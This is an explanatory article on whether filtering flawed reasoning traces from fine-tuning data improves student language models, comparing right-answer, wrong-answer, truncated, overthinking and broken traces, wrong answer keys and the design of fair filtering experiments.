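# Filtering flawed reasoning traces from fine-tuning data: whether it improves language models, and which flaws do the most harm

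## How reasoning traces become training data, and how a filter is tested

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They do better on mathematics, programming and science questions when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train models to do this largely through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model to reproduce example responses token by token. Yu, Guo and colleagues explain in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) that when the aim is reasoning, each example response consists of written-out steps followed by a final answer. The steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

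A capable model, the teacher, usually writes these traces, and another model, the student, learns to imitate them. Some traces contain mistakes, ramble or are cut off at the length limit, so most developers filter them before training. Filtering costs money and discards data. Experiments are needed to determine whether it improves the student and which flaws are most worth removing.

### From question to training example

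The work starts with questions that have known answers. To build a mathematics dataset, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Data Loop*, pooled 11.4 million questions from open datasets. They removed duplicates and questions that overlapped with the tests they planned to use, which left 4.3 million. They then dropped questions that were not mathematics or lacked a premise or a figure, along with proofs (hard to check automatically) and multiple-choice and true/false items (easy to guess), which left 3.3 million. A language model extracted the final answer from the solution that came with each question. This became the answer key, the reference answer stored with the question.

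Gao and colleagues then filtered the questions by difficulty. They discarded any question that a small model, Qwen3-8B, solved at least once in four quick attempts, and then any that a stronger model failed in all five attempts. This left about 460,000 questions, 4% of the original pool.

The teacher then writes the traces. Gao and colleagues had theirs produce five per question, and Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, went up to sixteen. A checker, which may be a program or another model, decides whether each trace's final answer matches the answer key. Keeping only the traces whose final answer the checker accepts is called answer filtering, or rejection sampling. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, checked mathematics answers first with a rule-based program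 and then with a language model. They also ran code against test cases and removed responses that broke the required format or repeated the same words too often.

In the pipeline that *RECAST* (2026) describes, the last step before training is a dataset builder that turns each accepted trace into a short chat. The question becomes the user's message, and the cleaned trace plus a standard answer line becomes the reply. The builder also enforces minimum and maximum lengths and checks again for leaked test questions. The student then trains on these chats, often for several epochs (passes over the data).

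### What the loss copies

Training adjusts the student's parameters to make a number called the loss smaller. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, define the SFT loss for one example as a sum over its tokens, which written out term by term is

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log p(y_1 \mid x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

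Here *x* is the question, *y*₁ to *y*_T are the tokens of the example response, and *p* is the probability that the student assigns to each token given the question and all earlier response tokens. The question's tokens normally add nothing to the sum. A response token that the student assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one it assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Tokens enter the sum in this formula the same way whether their step is right or wrong. An error can even change the student more than the correct text around it, because the tokens the student considers least likely produce the largest corrections. For example, if the student already gives a high probability to "33" after "48 − 15 =", but the training example continues with "23", the wrong number produces a large correction.

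Repetition and length enter training in the same way. A trace of 8,000 tokens adds 8,000 terms to the training loss and a trace of 200 tokens adds 200, unless the training code averages within each trace. The student also has to learn when to produce the marker that normally ends a response. Kopiczko and colleagues found that students finished only 24% of their test responses after a single pass over the training data, against about 89% after 32 passes. An unfinished response usually contains no answer to score.

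Students also pick up habits that checking the final answer would not catch. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had a model solve 935 mathematics problems under two conditions. In the first it saw only the problem, and in the second it also saw the answer and was asked to write reasoning that led to it. They kept only traces with the right final answer and trained a student on each set. Traces from the second condition tended to state the answer early and then justify it. The student trained on them did the same on new problems without being shown the answer, stating its final answer within the first fifth of the reasoning in 48.7% of responses, compared with 36.5% for the other student. It scored 78.9% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, while the other student scored 95.1%.

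However, a student does not memorise each trace separately, at least in the first few passes. It fits many traces at once, so thousands of sound examples tend to counteract an isolated error, but not a flawed habit that recurs throughout the dataset. A trace with a wrong answer may also contain mostly good steps, which students can learn from.

### Five kinds of flaw

Take a question simple enough to check by eye: *Pens come in packs of 12. Mira buys 4 packs and gives away 15 pens. How many pens does she have left?*

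| Version | Trace | Answer key | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 = 33. Answer: 33. | 33 | accepts |
| Wrong final answer | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 = 23. Answer: 23. | 33 | rejects |
| Step errors, right answer | 4 × 12 = 46. 46 − 15 = 33. Answer: 33. | 33 | accepts |
| Overthinking | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 = 33. Wait, check: 33 + 15 = 48. Yes. Or count the packs: 12, 24, 36, 48. Still 48. Could it mean 15 packs? No, she has only 4. So 33. Check once more: 48 − 15 = 33. Answer: 33. | 33 | accepts |
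| Truncated | 4 × 12 = 48. Now take away the 15 pens that | 33 | rejects |
| Sound trace, wrong key | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 = 33. Answer: 33. | 43 | rejects |

Answer filtering does a mixed job on this table. It removes the trace that ends in 23 and the one that breaks off. It lets through the trace with two cancelling slips and the one that goes on checking a settled result. And it throws away a perfectly good solution because somebody stored the wrong key. (With 43 as the key, it would also have admitted any trace that blundered its way to 43.)

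A *wrong-answer trace* is any trace whose final answer the checker rejects, even if that answer is correct, because a developer with a million traces can see only the checker's verdict. A *step error* is a mistake inside the reasoning, whatever the final answer. *Overthinking* is reasoning that continues, repeats or branches beyond what the question requires. A *truncated trace* breaks off before its reasoning or its answer is complete. The categories overlap, and a trace with truncated reasoning can still end with the right answer if a pipeline appends the stored answer to every trace without checking that the reasoning reached it.

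*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) includes a real trace in which the slips cancel out and the final answer is right. The problem asks in how many ways a student can choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if the choice must include English and at least one mathematics course. The teacher model split the problem into three cases and counted three ways in each, for the correct total of nine. But all three cases describe programmes containing both Algebra and Geometry, so the trace counts the same three programmes three times and misses the six with only one mathematics course. Chandra and colleagues read ten right-answer traces from each of two teacher models and judged four from one and two from the other to be fundamentally flawed. Twenty traces are too few for a reliable rate, but enough to show that the problem is not rare.

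### Harm per trace and how common the flaw is

"Which flaw does the most harm?" can mean two different things. It may ask how much damage one flawed trace does, or how much damage all the traces with that flaw do together. The second depends on how many there are. Here is an invented dataset of 100,000 traces:

| Flaw | Number of traces | Accuracy points lost per 1,000 such traces | Total points lost |
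|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Wrong final answer | 15,000 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Overthinking | 40,000 | 0.03 | 1.2 |

In this example, truncation is the most harmful flaw per trace, nearly seventeen times as harmful as overthinking. But overthinking affects so many more traces that it does more harm in total, so a developer who could fix only one flaw should fix overthinking. Deleting the 40,000 overthinking traces instead of fixing them would also remove whatever the student would have learned from them. A filtering experiment therefore measures the harm avoided minus the value lost.

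The multiplication is exact only if harm grows in proportion to the number of bad traces, which is only roughly true. Chandra and colleagues mixed deliberately nonsensical solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, into traces that reached the right answer, and trained a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on each mixture. Its accuracy on competition mathematics was 23% with no nonsensical solutions, 18% when they made up a quarter of the traces, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all the traces were nonsensical. For this model and this extreme kind of flaw, the decline is close enough to a straight line for rough estimates.

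The prevalence of flawed traces varies widely between datasets. *MMFineReason* (2026), a dataset of questions with images, lost roughly 20% of its traces to format and answer checks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports that between 60% and 95% of its teachers' Greek traces passed the answer check, depending on the source of the questions. Chandra and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each grade-school arithmetic problem, yet their wrong-answer set covered only 594 problems, compared with 6,913 in the right-answer set. The most common flaw in one dataset can be rare in another, so a ranking of flaws by total harm does not carry over between datasets.

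### What a fair test of a filter needs

A good way to test a filter is to train one student on the filtered data and another on a matched control, which is a set of equal size made without the filter, using the same questions where possible. Training the second student on all the data is a poor test, because the two sets then differ in size as well as in quality.

Guha and colleagues included random selection as a control when they compared filters. For each filter, they generated 63,200 answers, applied the filter, and sampled 31,600 from what remained. On mathematics data, a student trained on a random half of the answers averaged 41.6% over eight tests, and one trained on the full set averaged 41.9%, each with a standard error of 0.4. Discarding half the data at random made almost no difference, so a filter that matches the full dataset at half the size may be no better than random selection.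 *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) reports the same pattern for methods that select examples by difficulty. Half the data did about as well as all of it, and random selection was often the best method.

Making the two sets equal in size is not quite enough. Teachers fail more often on hard questions, so an answer filter also leaves a larger share of easy ones, and a difference in the students' scores could come from the correct answers or from the easier questions. Using the same questions in both sets removes this ambiguity but leaves less data. For a programming test, Chandra and colleagues cut each set to 354 examples, and even then their right-answer and wrong-answer sets shared only 250 problems. The traces in the two sets can also differ in length. Lee and colleagues controlled for this by training a third student on traces that the teacher wrote without seeing the answer, shortened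 to the length of those it wrote with the answer shown. This student scored 95.0%, so length does not explain the 16-point gap they found.

*Beyond the Answer* (2026) separates the choice of traces from the training "recipe", meaning how often the student sees each example, how the loss is divided up, and how many updates the training makes. A test of a filter should change only the traces, because the recipe also affects accuracy. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates at 51,200 and trained the model Olmo3-7B either once on 51,200 examples or sixteen times on 3,200 of them, drawn at random. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 17.7% with the large set and 42.3% with the small one. Any filter that shrinks the data while the number of updates stays the same could therefore raise accuracy partly through repetition alone. Holding the number of passes fixed instead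 gives the filtered set fewer updates. Comparing the filtered set with a control set of the same size, trained with the same recipe, avoids both problems.

Luck in training is a further problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the starting values of the weights they added to the model. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had earlier picked 15,607 traces for good structure and predicted that these would beat a random draw of the same size by more than 2 points. The selected traces gave 69.5, the random ones 69.0. To detect a true difference of Δ points in nine experiments out of ten, when scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, each arm needs roughly

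$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

training runs. With their σ of 4.4, a 6.3-point effect needs about 11 runs per arm and a 3.2-point effect about 40. A 2-point effect would need about 100. Three runs pin down σ only loosely, and other set-ups may well be steadier: with a σ of 1 point, six runs per arm would do for the same 2-point effect. But a developer who trains each arm once has no way of knowing which situation applies.

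Finally, the test has to be large enough. One question is worth 2.5 points on a 40-question test and 3.3 on the 30-question AIME. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models twenty times each, without retraining them, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on tests of this size. They advise averaging at least ten runs. Averaging reduces the randomness from how a model samples its answers, but not the error from having few questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 8 points on a 40-question test and 2.2 points on a 500-question one. Telling two such models apart when they differ by 2 points takes nearly 5,000 questions if their scores are treated as independent. Comparing them question by question takes fewer,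 since both tend to fail on the same hard items.

Adding more test questions will not show whether a gain is limited to one family of models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) notes that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, which many of these experiments use as students. A filter that helps a Qwen student therefore also needs to be tested on a student from another family.

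## Traces that end in a wrong answer

Most developers discard a trace when a checker rejects its final answer, because they expect a model trained on wrong answers to produce more of them. Researchers can test this directly by training one model on traces with right answers and another on traces with wrong answers, then giving both the same tests. In mathematics, the model trained on wrong answers usually scores at most about four points below the other, and both score well above where they were before fine-tuning. The gap is far wider on a few other tasks.

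### Wrong answers compared with broken reasoning

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematics traces that ended in the right answer, all written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with altered data. In one version they used about as many traces that ended in a wrong answer. In the others they kept the right-answer traces but changed digits at random, cut sentences containing words such as "wait", or shuffled, deleted or replaced some of the reasoning steps.

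| Training data | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 56.7 |
| Right-answer traces | 66.3 |
| Wrong-answer traces | 63.1 |
| Digits randomised: half / 70% / all | 64.2 / 62.0 / 2.7 |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" cut | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled: a third / two thirds / all | 62.3 / 57.2 / 56.1 |
| Steps deleted: a third / two thirds / all | 62.3 / 53.5 / 49.5 |
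| Steps replaced with steps from other traces: a third / two thirds / all | 63.7 / 52.0 / 44.5 |

Training on right-answer traces raised accuracy by 9.6 points, while training on wrong-answer traces raised it by 6.4, a third less. The size of that gap is uncertain because most of it came from AIME 2024, where the two student models scored 40% and 30%, or twelve and nine questions out of thirty. They tied on AMC 2023 and finished 0.6 points apart on MATH-500.

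Breaking up the reasoning did much more harm. Students trained on fully shuffled traces did no better than the original model, and students whose traces had every step deleted or replaced did worse. Deletion also shortens the traces, which could account for part of the loss, but replacement keeps them about as long as before and did even more harm. The student trained on shuffled traces copied the phrasing of careful reasoning without reasoning carefully. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

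All of these broken traces would pass an answer filter, because Li and colleagues altered only the reasoning and left the worked solution and final answer untouched. The filter would have removed the flaw that lowered the score by 3 points and kept flaws that lowered it by between 10 and 22. These figures measure harm per trace, not how often such traces occur, and a teacher model is unlikely to shuffle its own steps. Li and colleagues' conclusion that content hardly matters compared with structure holds for moderate damage to the content, but the student trained on fully randomised digits scored 2.7%.

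Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compared right-answer and wrong-answer traces on more student models. Their teacher, Qwen3-4B, generated 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics questions. The checker accepted 22,222 of them and rejected 25,778, and the researchers trained each student once on each set. With the usual SFT loss, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 0.4 points higher on five mathematics tests after training on wrong-answer traces than after training on right-answer traces. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 0.6 points lower, Qwen2.5-7B 1.2 points lower and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 2.5 points lower. Across these models, with a second loss function included, wrong-answer traces produced 94.7% of the gain that right-answer traces did.

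They repeated the comparison with the teacher in its "thinking" mode, which produces much longer traces. The gap was 0.5 points for the 1.7B student and 2.1 points for the 4B student.

This design favours the wrong-answer set in two ways. The set is 16% larger, so the student models trained on it received more updates over the same three epochs. It also has a larger share of hard questions, because the teacher gets those wrong more often. With equal sizes and the same questions, the gap might well have been wider.

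### Human, right-answer and wrong-answer traces

Chandra and colleagues added a third kind of data, solutions written by people. For each question they also sampled solutions from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, and sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They then trained small models on each kind. The tasks were grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500), short Python programs (MBPP) and Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the best test accuracy each small model reached during training, with the average in brackets where they report one.

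| Task | Student | Human-written (%) | Right-answer (%) | Wrong-answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 (22) | 38 (30) | 40 (30) |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 (25) | 58 (48) | 59 (49) |
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17 (14) | 23 (19) | 19 (16) |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 (17) | 22 (18) | 23 (15) |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 49 | 43 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | none exist | 36 (30) | 16 (13) |
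| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | none exist | 38 (34) | 21 (18) |

Training on model-written traces with wrong answers beat training on correct human solutions on three tasks. Chandra and colleagues attribute this mainly to style, because text by another language model is closer to what the student would write and so is easier to learn from. On the MATH questions, Gemma-2-2B began training with a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong-answer traces. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without changing their logic, Gemma-2-2B's best score rose from 17% to 20%. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached with right-answer traces.

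This helps when choosing between human and synthetic data. It has little bearing on answer filtering, where a developer with model-written traces chooses between keeping only those with right answers and keeping them all. For that choice, the relevant comparison is between right-answer and wrong-answer traces from the same teacher.

On GSM8K, the wrong-answer and right-answer traces worked equally well as training data. The 2-point lead for wrong-answer traces with Gemma-2-2B disappears in the averages, and each set had only 594 traces. The sets also used different questions, because a wrong-answer trace can only come from a question that the teacher failed at least once in 64 attempts, while the right-answer traces were drawn at random from a much larger and mostly easier pool.

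Gemma-2-2B averaged 22.3% on MATH-500 after training on traces with right answers, and 18.3% after training on traces with wrong answers. This difference of about 4 points is the best-supported figure in the table, because Chandra and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and found standard deviations below one point.

They chose the best score by looking at the test results, which inflates every student model's score and can change the ranking. By best score on MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B did one point better when trained on wrong-answer traces than on right-answer ones. By average score, it did three points worse with wrong-answer traces than with right-answer ones, and two points worse than with human solutions.

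Countdown is the clear exception, with gaps of 16 to 20 points across three student models. One of the puzzles asks for 57 from the numbers 50, 42, 63 and 86. The right-answer trace takes 86 − 50 = 36, adds 63 to get 99 and subtracts 42. The wrong-answer trace starts with 63 − 6 = 57 but never makes the 6, and its final expression equals 31. A word-problem trace can use a sound method and slip only at the end, but in Countdown the search for the right combination is the whole task, so a wrong answer means that the search failed. Even so, students trained only on failed searches scored 5 to 10 points higher than the same models given four worked examples and no training.

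### What a student can learn from a wrong trace

Chandra and colleagues read small samples of traces by hand and found that some right answers rested on bad reasoning. They also read ten wrong-answer traces from each of the same two teachers and found only minor problems in six from one and seven from the other. In one, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, and one bag tears and loses half its contents. The first three of the trace's four steps are worth imitating, as they correctly work out 6 kilos per bag, 3 lost and 3 left in the torn bag. The last step counts the three intact bags at 3 kilos each instead of 6, which gives 12 instead of the correct 21.

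Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on traces that ended in wrong answers, then tested it on the same questions. It got 34.6% right, compared with 13.1% before fine-tuning and 36.4% after training on right answers. A model that had memorised the wrong answers should have done badly on these questions, so it had evidently learned how to work through a problem instead.

One reason may be that wrong answers often differ from each other. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined many attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct at the same problems. On some problems the model rarely failed, but its failures ended in many different answers. Other failures reflected a persistent misconception. Scattered errors should largely cancel out in training, while a student model can learn a misconception that recurs across many traces. If so, recurring misconceptions are more worth filtering out than scattered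 errors, though none of these experiments separates the two.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their wrong-answer set contains many near-misses from a competent teacher, and that their result may not extend to reasoning that breaks down completely. The experiment in which Chandra and colleagues mixed nonsensical solutions into right-answer traces suggests that the result does not extend that far. In one of those solutions, the teacher model calculates how many lemons go into 4 gallons of lemonade by multiplying a ratio by the square root of the number of lemons.

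Gemma-2-2B scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 when a quarter of its training traces were nonsensical than when it was trained on clean traces from the same teacher. Training it entirely on ordinary wrong-answer traces lowered the score slightly less, by 4 points. Chandra and colleagues describe the model as tolerant of nonsensical traces because it still scored a point higher with that mix than with human-written solutions, but human-written solutions are the wrong baseline for judging a filter.

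Near-misses may be worth adding when right-answer traces are scarce. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 right-answer traces, and it averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests. Adding five wrong-answer traces for every right one raised the average to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right-answer traces grew. Part of it probably came from longer training, because the number of epochs was fixed at 15, so six times as much data meant six times as many updates.

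### Filtering compared with no filtering

Experiments that train only on traces with wrong answers exaggerate the problem a developer faces. Suppose that a quarter of the teacher's traces are wrong, that training only on wrong traces would lower the model's score by 4 points, and that the harm grows in proportion to the share of wrong traces. Leaving them in would then lower the score by about 1 point, and filtering them out would have to recover that point with a quarter less data.

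Guha and colleagues ran this more realistic comparison. Their first large dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, contained only traces that matched a reference answer or passed unit tests. For its successor, they compared several answer filters with a random selection of the same size. On mathematics data, training on the random selection gave an average score of 41.6% over eight tests, and no filter beat it. Keeping the shortest answers gave 41.1%, as did removing answers that were not entirely in English. Filtering by GPT-4o-mini's judgement of whether each answer was correct gave 40.0%, and removing answers with long paragraphs gave 38.0%.

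For code, the best filter was a simple text classifier trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's. For science, the best filter kept the longest answers. Neither worked noticeably better than using all the data, and the final dataset of 1.2 million traces was built without filtering answers.

Surprisingly, the correctness check did worse than random selection. On the mathematics tests alone, training on the traces GPT-4o-mini approved gave a score of 61.4%, compared with 64.8% for randomly selected traces, a gap of more than two standard errors. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o-mini judged the traces poorly, since it had no answer key and DeepSeek-R1, which wrote them, is much better at mathematics. If it mostly approved short solutions to easy problems, the filter would have removed some of the best training material. Guha and colleagues also tried a majority vote,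 in which GPT-4o-mini selected the answers that matched the most common of sixteen, but this did not help either. Their results are good evidence against filtering with a weak judge, but they do not show what filtering with an accurate answer key would achieve.

Programming offers a better checker, because a computer can run the code. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, collected 445,618 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to competitive programming questions that came with unit tests. About a third passed. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on all the solutions, on the 151,251 that passed, and on an equal number that failed:

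| Training data | Traces | LiveCodeBench (%) | CodeContests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Passing solutions | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failing solutions | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

Filtering by execution lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 7 points, and training on failing programs improved the student model more than training on working ones. However, neither comparison isolates the effect of correctness. The full set is three times the size of the filtered one, and there is no matched control trained on a random third of the full set. The passing and failing sets are the same size, but Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions came from harder questions.

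### How answer filtering removes hard questions

Answer filtering can tilt the training data heavily towards easy questions. In an invented example, a set has 1,000 easy, 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard questions, and the teacher gets them right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, respectively. The table shows the expected number of traces that each procedure adds to the training data.

| Procedure | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard share | Traces the teacher must write |
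|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace per question, no filter | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33% | 3,000 |
| One trace per question, keep right answers | 900 | 500 | 100 | 7% | 3,000 |
| One trace per question, keep wrong answers | 100 | 500 | 900 | 60% | 3,000 |
| Sixteen traces per question, keep all right answers | 14,400 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 7% | 48,000 |
| Try until right, at most sixteen times | 1,000 | 1,000 | 815 | 29% | about 11,300 |

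Dropping a question after one failed attempt cuts the share of hard questions from 33% to 7%. The rejected traces skew toward hard questions, so training on them can work better than training on correct traces, even if every error does some harm.

A developer can correct the mix of easy and hard questions by having the teacher try each question until it gets one right answer and then stop. At a 10% success rate, the chance of at least one right answer in sixteen attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. In this example, the teacher has to write nearly four times as many traces. Writing more traces per question does not correct the mix if the developer keeps every right answer, because easy questions then supply even more of them.

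The more attempts a teacher model needs before the checker accepts an answer, the more likely that answer is a lucky guess or an error that matches a wrong answer key.

It is less clear how much losing the hard questions matters. Guha and colleagues found that choosing questions well helped more than choosing answers. Selecting the mathematics questions that drew the longest answers gained about 4 points over random questions, and selecting the code questions that a model rated hardest gained about 6. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trained a software-engineering agent, also found a benefit from selecting problems. Leaving out problems on which the teacher's attempts all passed or all failed raised the share of issues the agent resolved to 57.8%, from 54.2% with a random draw from all the successful attempts. Problems with no successes could not contribute to either set, so the gain must have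 come from removing the problems that the teacher always solved.

By contrast, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, each only on questions it could already answer correctly at least seven times out of eight. Only 444 questions qualified for one model and 643 for the other, and they sampled many traces per question. The gains were close to those from 3,000 random questions. In another test, 500 questions with 128 attempts each did as well as 16,000 questions with four attempts each.

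The results may conflict because the traces differ. In these experiments Yu and colleagues used a teacher in its ordinary mode, whose solutions average around 1,300 tokens. Guha and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, which Ahmad and colleagues found reasons for much longer on hard problems than on easy ones. Hard questions could be valuable mainly because they draw out long searches with false starts and corrections. If so, there would be less reason to prefer them when the teacher writes brief solutions to everything. Giving the same easy and hard questions to both kinds of teacher would test this guess.

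### Uses of wrong traces other than imitation

A developer who has paid for wrong traces can also train a student to avoid them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, do this with a two-stage method called Reinforcement Distillation, or REDI. Their data came from a pipeline that kept sampling each question until the teacher got it right, so many questions had both a right trace and at least one earlier failure. In the first stage they applied ordinary SFT to 78,000 right-answer traces. In the second they used 53,000 pairs, each with a right trace *y*⁺ and a wrong trace *y*⁻ for the same question *x*, and minimised

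$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\log p(y^{+}\mid x)}{|y^{+}|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log p(y^{-}\mid x)}{|y^{-}|}$$

The first term raises the probability of the right trace, and the second lowers the probability of the wrong one. Dividing by the number of tokens, |*y*|, stops long traces from dominating. The strength of the penalty on the wrong trace is set by α, which lies between 0 and 1. When α is 0, the model learns only to imitate right answers.

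The pens problem from the previous section shows why α should be below 1. The right and wrong traces both begin "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 =" and first differ at the next number, which is 33 in the right trace and 23 in the wrong one. At α = 1, the two terms cancel over the shared opening, so the student learns only from the point where the traces differ. At α = 0.8, training still raises the probability of the opening, at a fifth of full strength, so the student keeps learning the good steps while it learns to prefer 33 to 23.

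Real traces overlap less neatly, and penalising a wrong trace can lower the probability of similar text in a right one. Xu and colleagues saw training collapse this way when the learning rate was badly tuned, as the probabilities of right and wrong traces fell together. They had first tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs that restrains the student from drifting from its starting point. A strong restraint made training stable but lowered accuracy. With the best learning rate for each setting, a weak restraint reached 82.3% on MATH-500 and one ten times stronger reached 81.2%. REDI has no restraint of this kind and relies instead on giving wrong traces a smaller weight.

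With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the student, REDI averaged 49.5% over five tests, while five epochs of SFT on only the traces with right answers averaged 45.8%. Accuracy under SFT had levelled off by the fifth epoch, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the gap. A trace counted as right only if two checkers both accepted it, so the traces labelled wrong must include some sound ones that a checker misjudged.

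A less drastic option than discarding a failed trace is to keep it but train only on its good steps. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tested this on agents that repair real software, where many attempts do much of the job properly but fail the final tests. They had a language model judge each step, then excluded the bad steps from the loss but left them visible as context, so the student could learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. Discarding failed attempts altogether improved the share of issues resolved by 2.4%, while masking only their bad steps improved it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

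### Weaker teachers and self-training

Guha and colleagues found that a less accurate model can be the better teacher, which suggests that correct answers alone don't make a good trace. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 to 23 points on three of their tests, yet models trained on QwQ-32B's traces averaged higher scores than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, by 1.9 points when the training data was code and 2.6 when it was mathematics. Lower accuracy is not an advantage in itself, and a third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did far worse than either.

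The match between teacher and student also matters, and in one experiment the choice of teacher made more difference than filtering out wrong answers. Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already scored 53% on MATH-500. Traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT lowered its average to 48% when their answers were right and 49% when they were wrong. With traces from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, its average stayed at 53% either way.

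Filtering matters more when a model learns from its own traces. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% on MATH-500 after training on its own right answers and 15% after training on its own wrong ones, which was lower than its score after training on human-written solutions. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a much larger effect for GLM-4.6, which was trained on 1,181 of its own attempts at long agent tasks. When the attempts had passed a quality filter, the model averaged 0.421 over five benchmarks, up from its original score. The same number of unfiltered attempts lowered its average to 0.205. On one benchmark, the model scored 0.618 with filtering and 0.090 without.

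The difference from the mathematics experiments makes sense because a stronger teacher's failed attempt can still show a student something new. A model's own attempts contain only what it can already do, so most of the new information comes from the choice of which attempts to keep. However, the *daVinci-Agency* filter selected for overall quality, so its effect cannot be attributed entirely to checking final results.

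## Wrong answer keys and faulty checkers

The previous section counted a trace as wrong whenever the checker rejected its answer, but some of those traces were probably right. An answer key can contain a mistake, and a checker can fail to recognise a correct answer written in another form. In SFT, these errors matter mainly because they make the filter discard sound traces and occasionally admit bad ones. In reinforcement learning, they affect training more directly, because the key determines which answers earn a reward.

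### What a filter does with a wrong key

The trace's answer and the answer key can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases:

| Trace's answer | Answer key | What the filter does | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keeps the trace | Gains a sound example |
| Wrong | Right | Discards it | Avoids an error |
| Right | Wrong | Discards it | Loses a sound example |
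| Wrong | Wrong | Discards it, unless the two wrong answers match | Usually avoids an error, but a match lets one in |

Even when the answer key is right, a checker can discard sound traces because it is too strict, or admit bad ones because it is too lenient, as when a set of unit tests leaves out edge cases.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 questions, 5% of the answer keys are wrong, and the teacher writes one trace per question. Suppose also that the teacher's errors are unrelated to the errors in the keys, and that a wrong trace never matches a wrong key.

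| | Teacher right 80% of the time | Teacher right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Kept: right answer, right key | 7,600 | 9,215 |
| Discarded: wrong answer, right key | 1,900 | 285 |
| Discarded: right answer, wrong key | 400 | 485 |
| Discarded: wrong answer, wrong key | 100 | 15 |
| All discarded traces | 2,400 | 785 |
| Share of discarded traces with a right answer | 17% | 62% |

The better teacher makes far fewer mistakes of its own, so most of its discarded traces are there because of the key. If the teacher is right with probability *a* and a fraction *e* of the keys is wrong, the share of discarded traces with a right answer is

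$$\frac{ae}{ae + (1-a)}$$

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, more than half of the traces marked wrong will actually have correct answers once the teacher's accuracy passes about 95%. Most of the reasoning in such a set would be sound, so training on it would reveal little about the effect of errors.

This does not explain why wrong-answer traces worked so well in the study by Yu and colleagues described in the previous section. Their teacher was much weaker, and the checker rejected more than half of its traces. If 5% of the answer keys were wrong, only about one in 22 rejected traces would have had the right answer.

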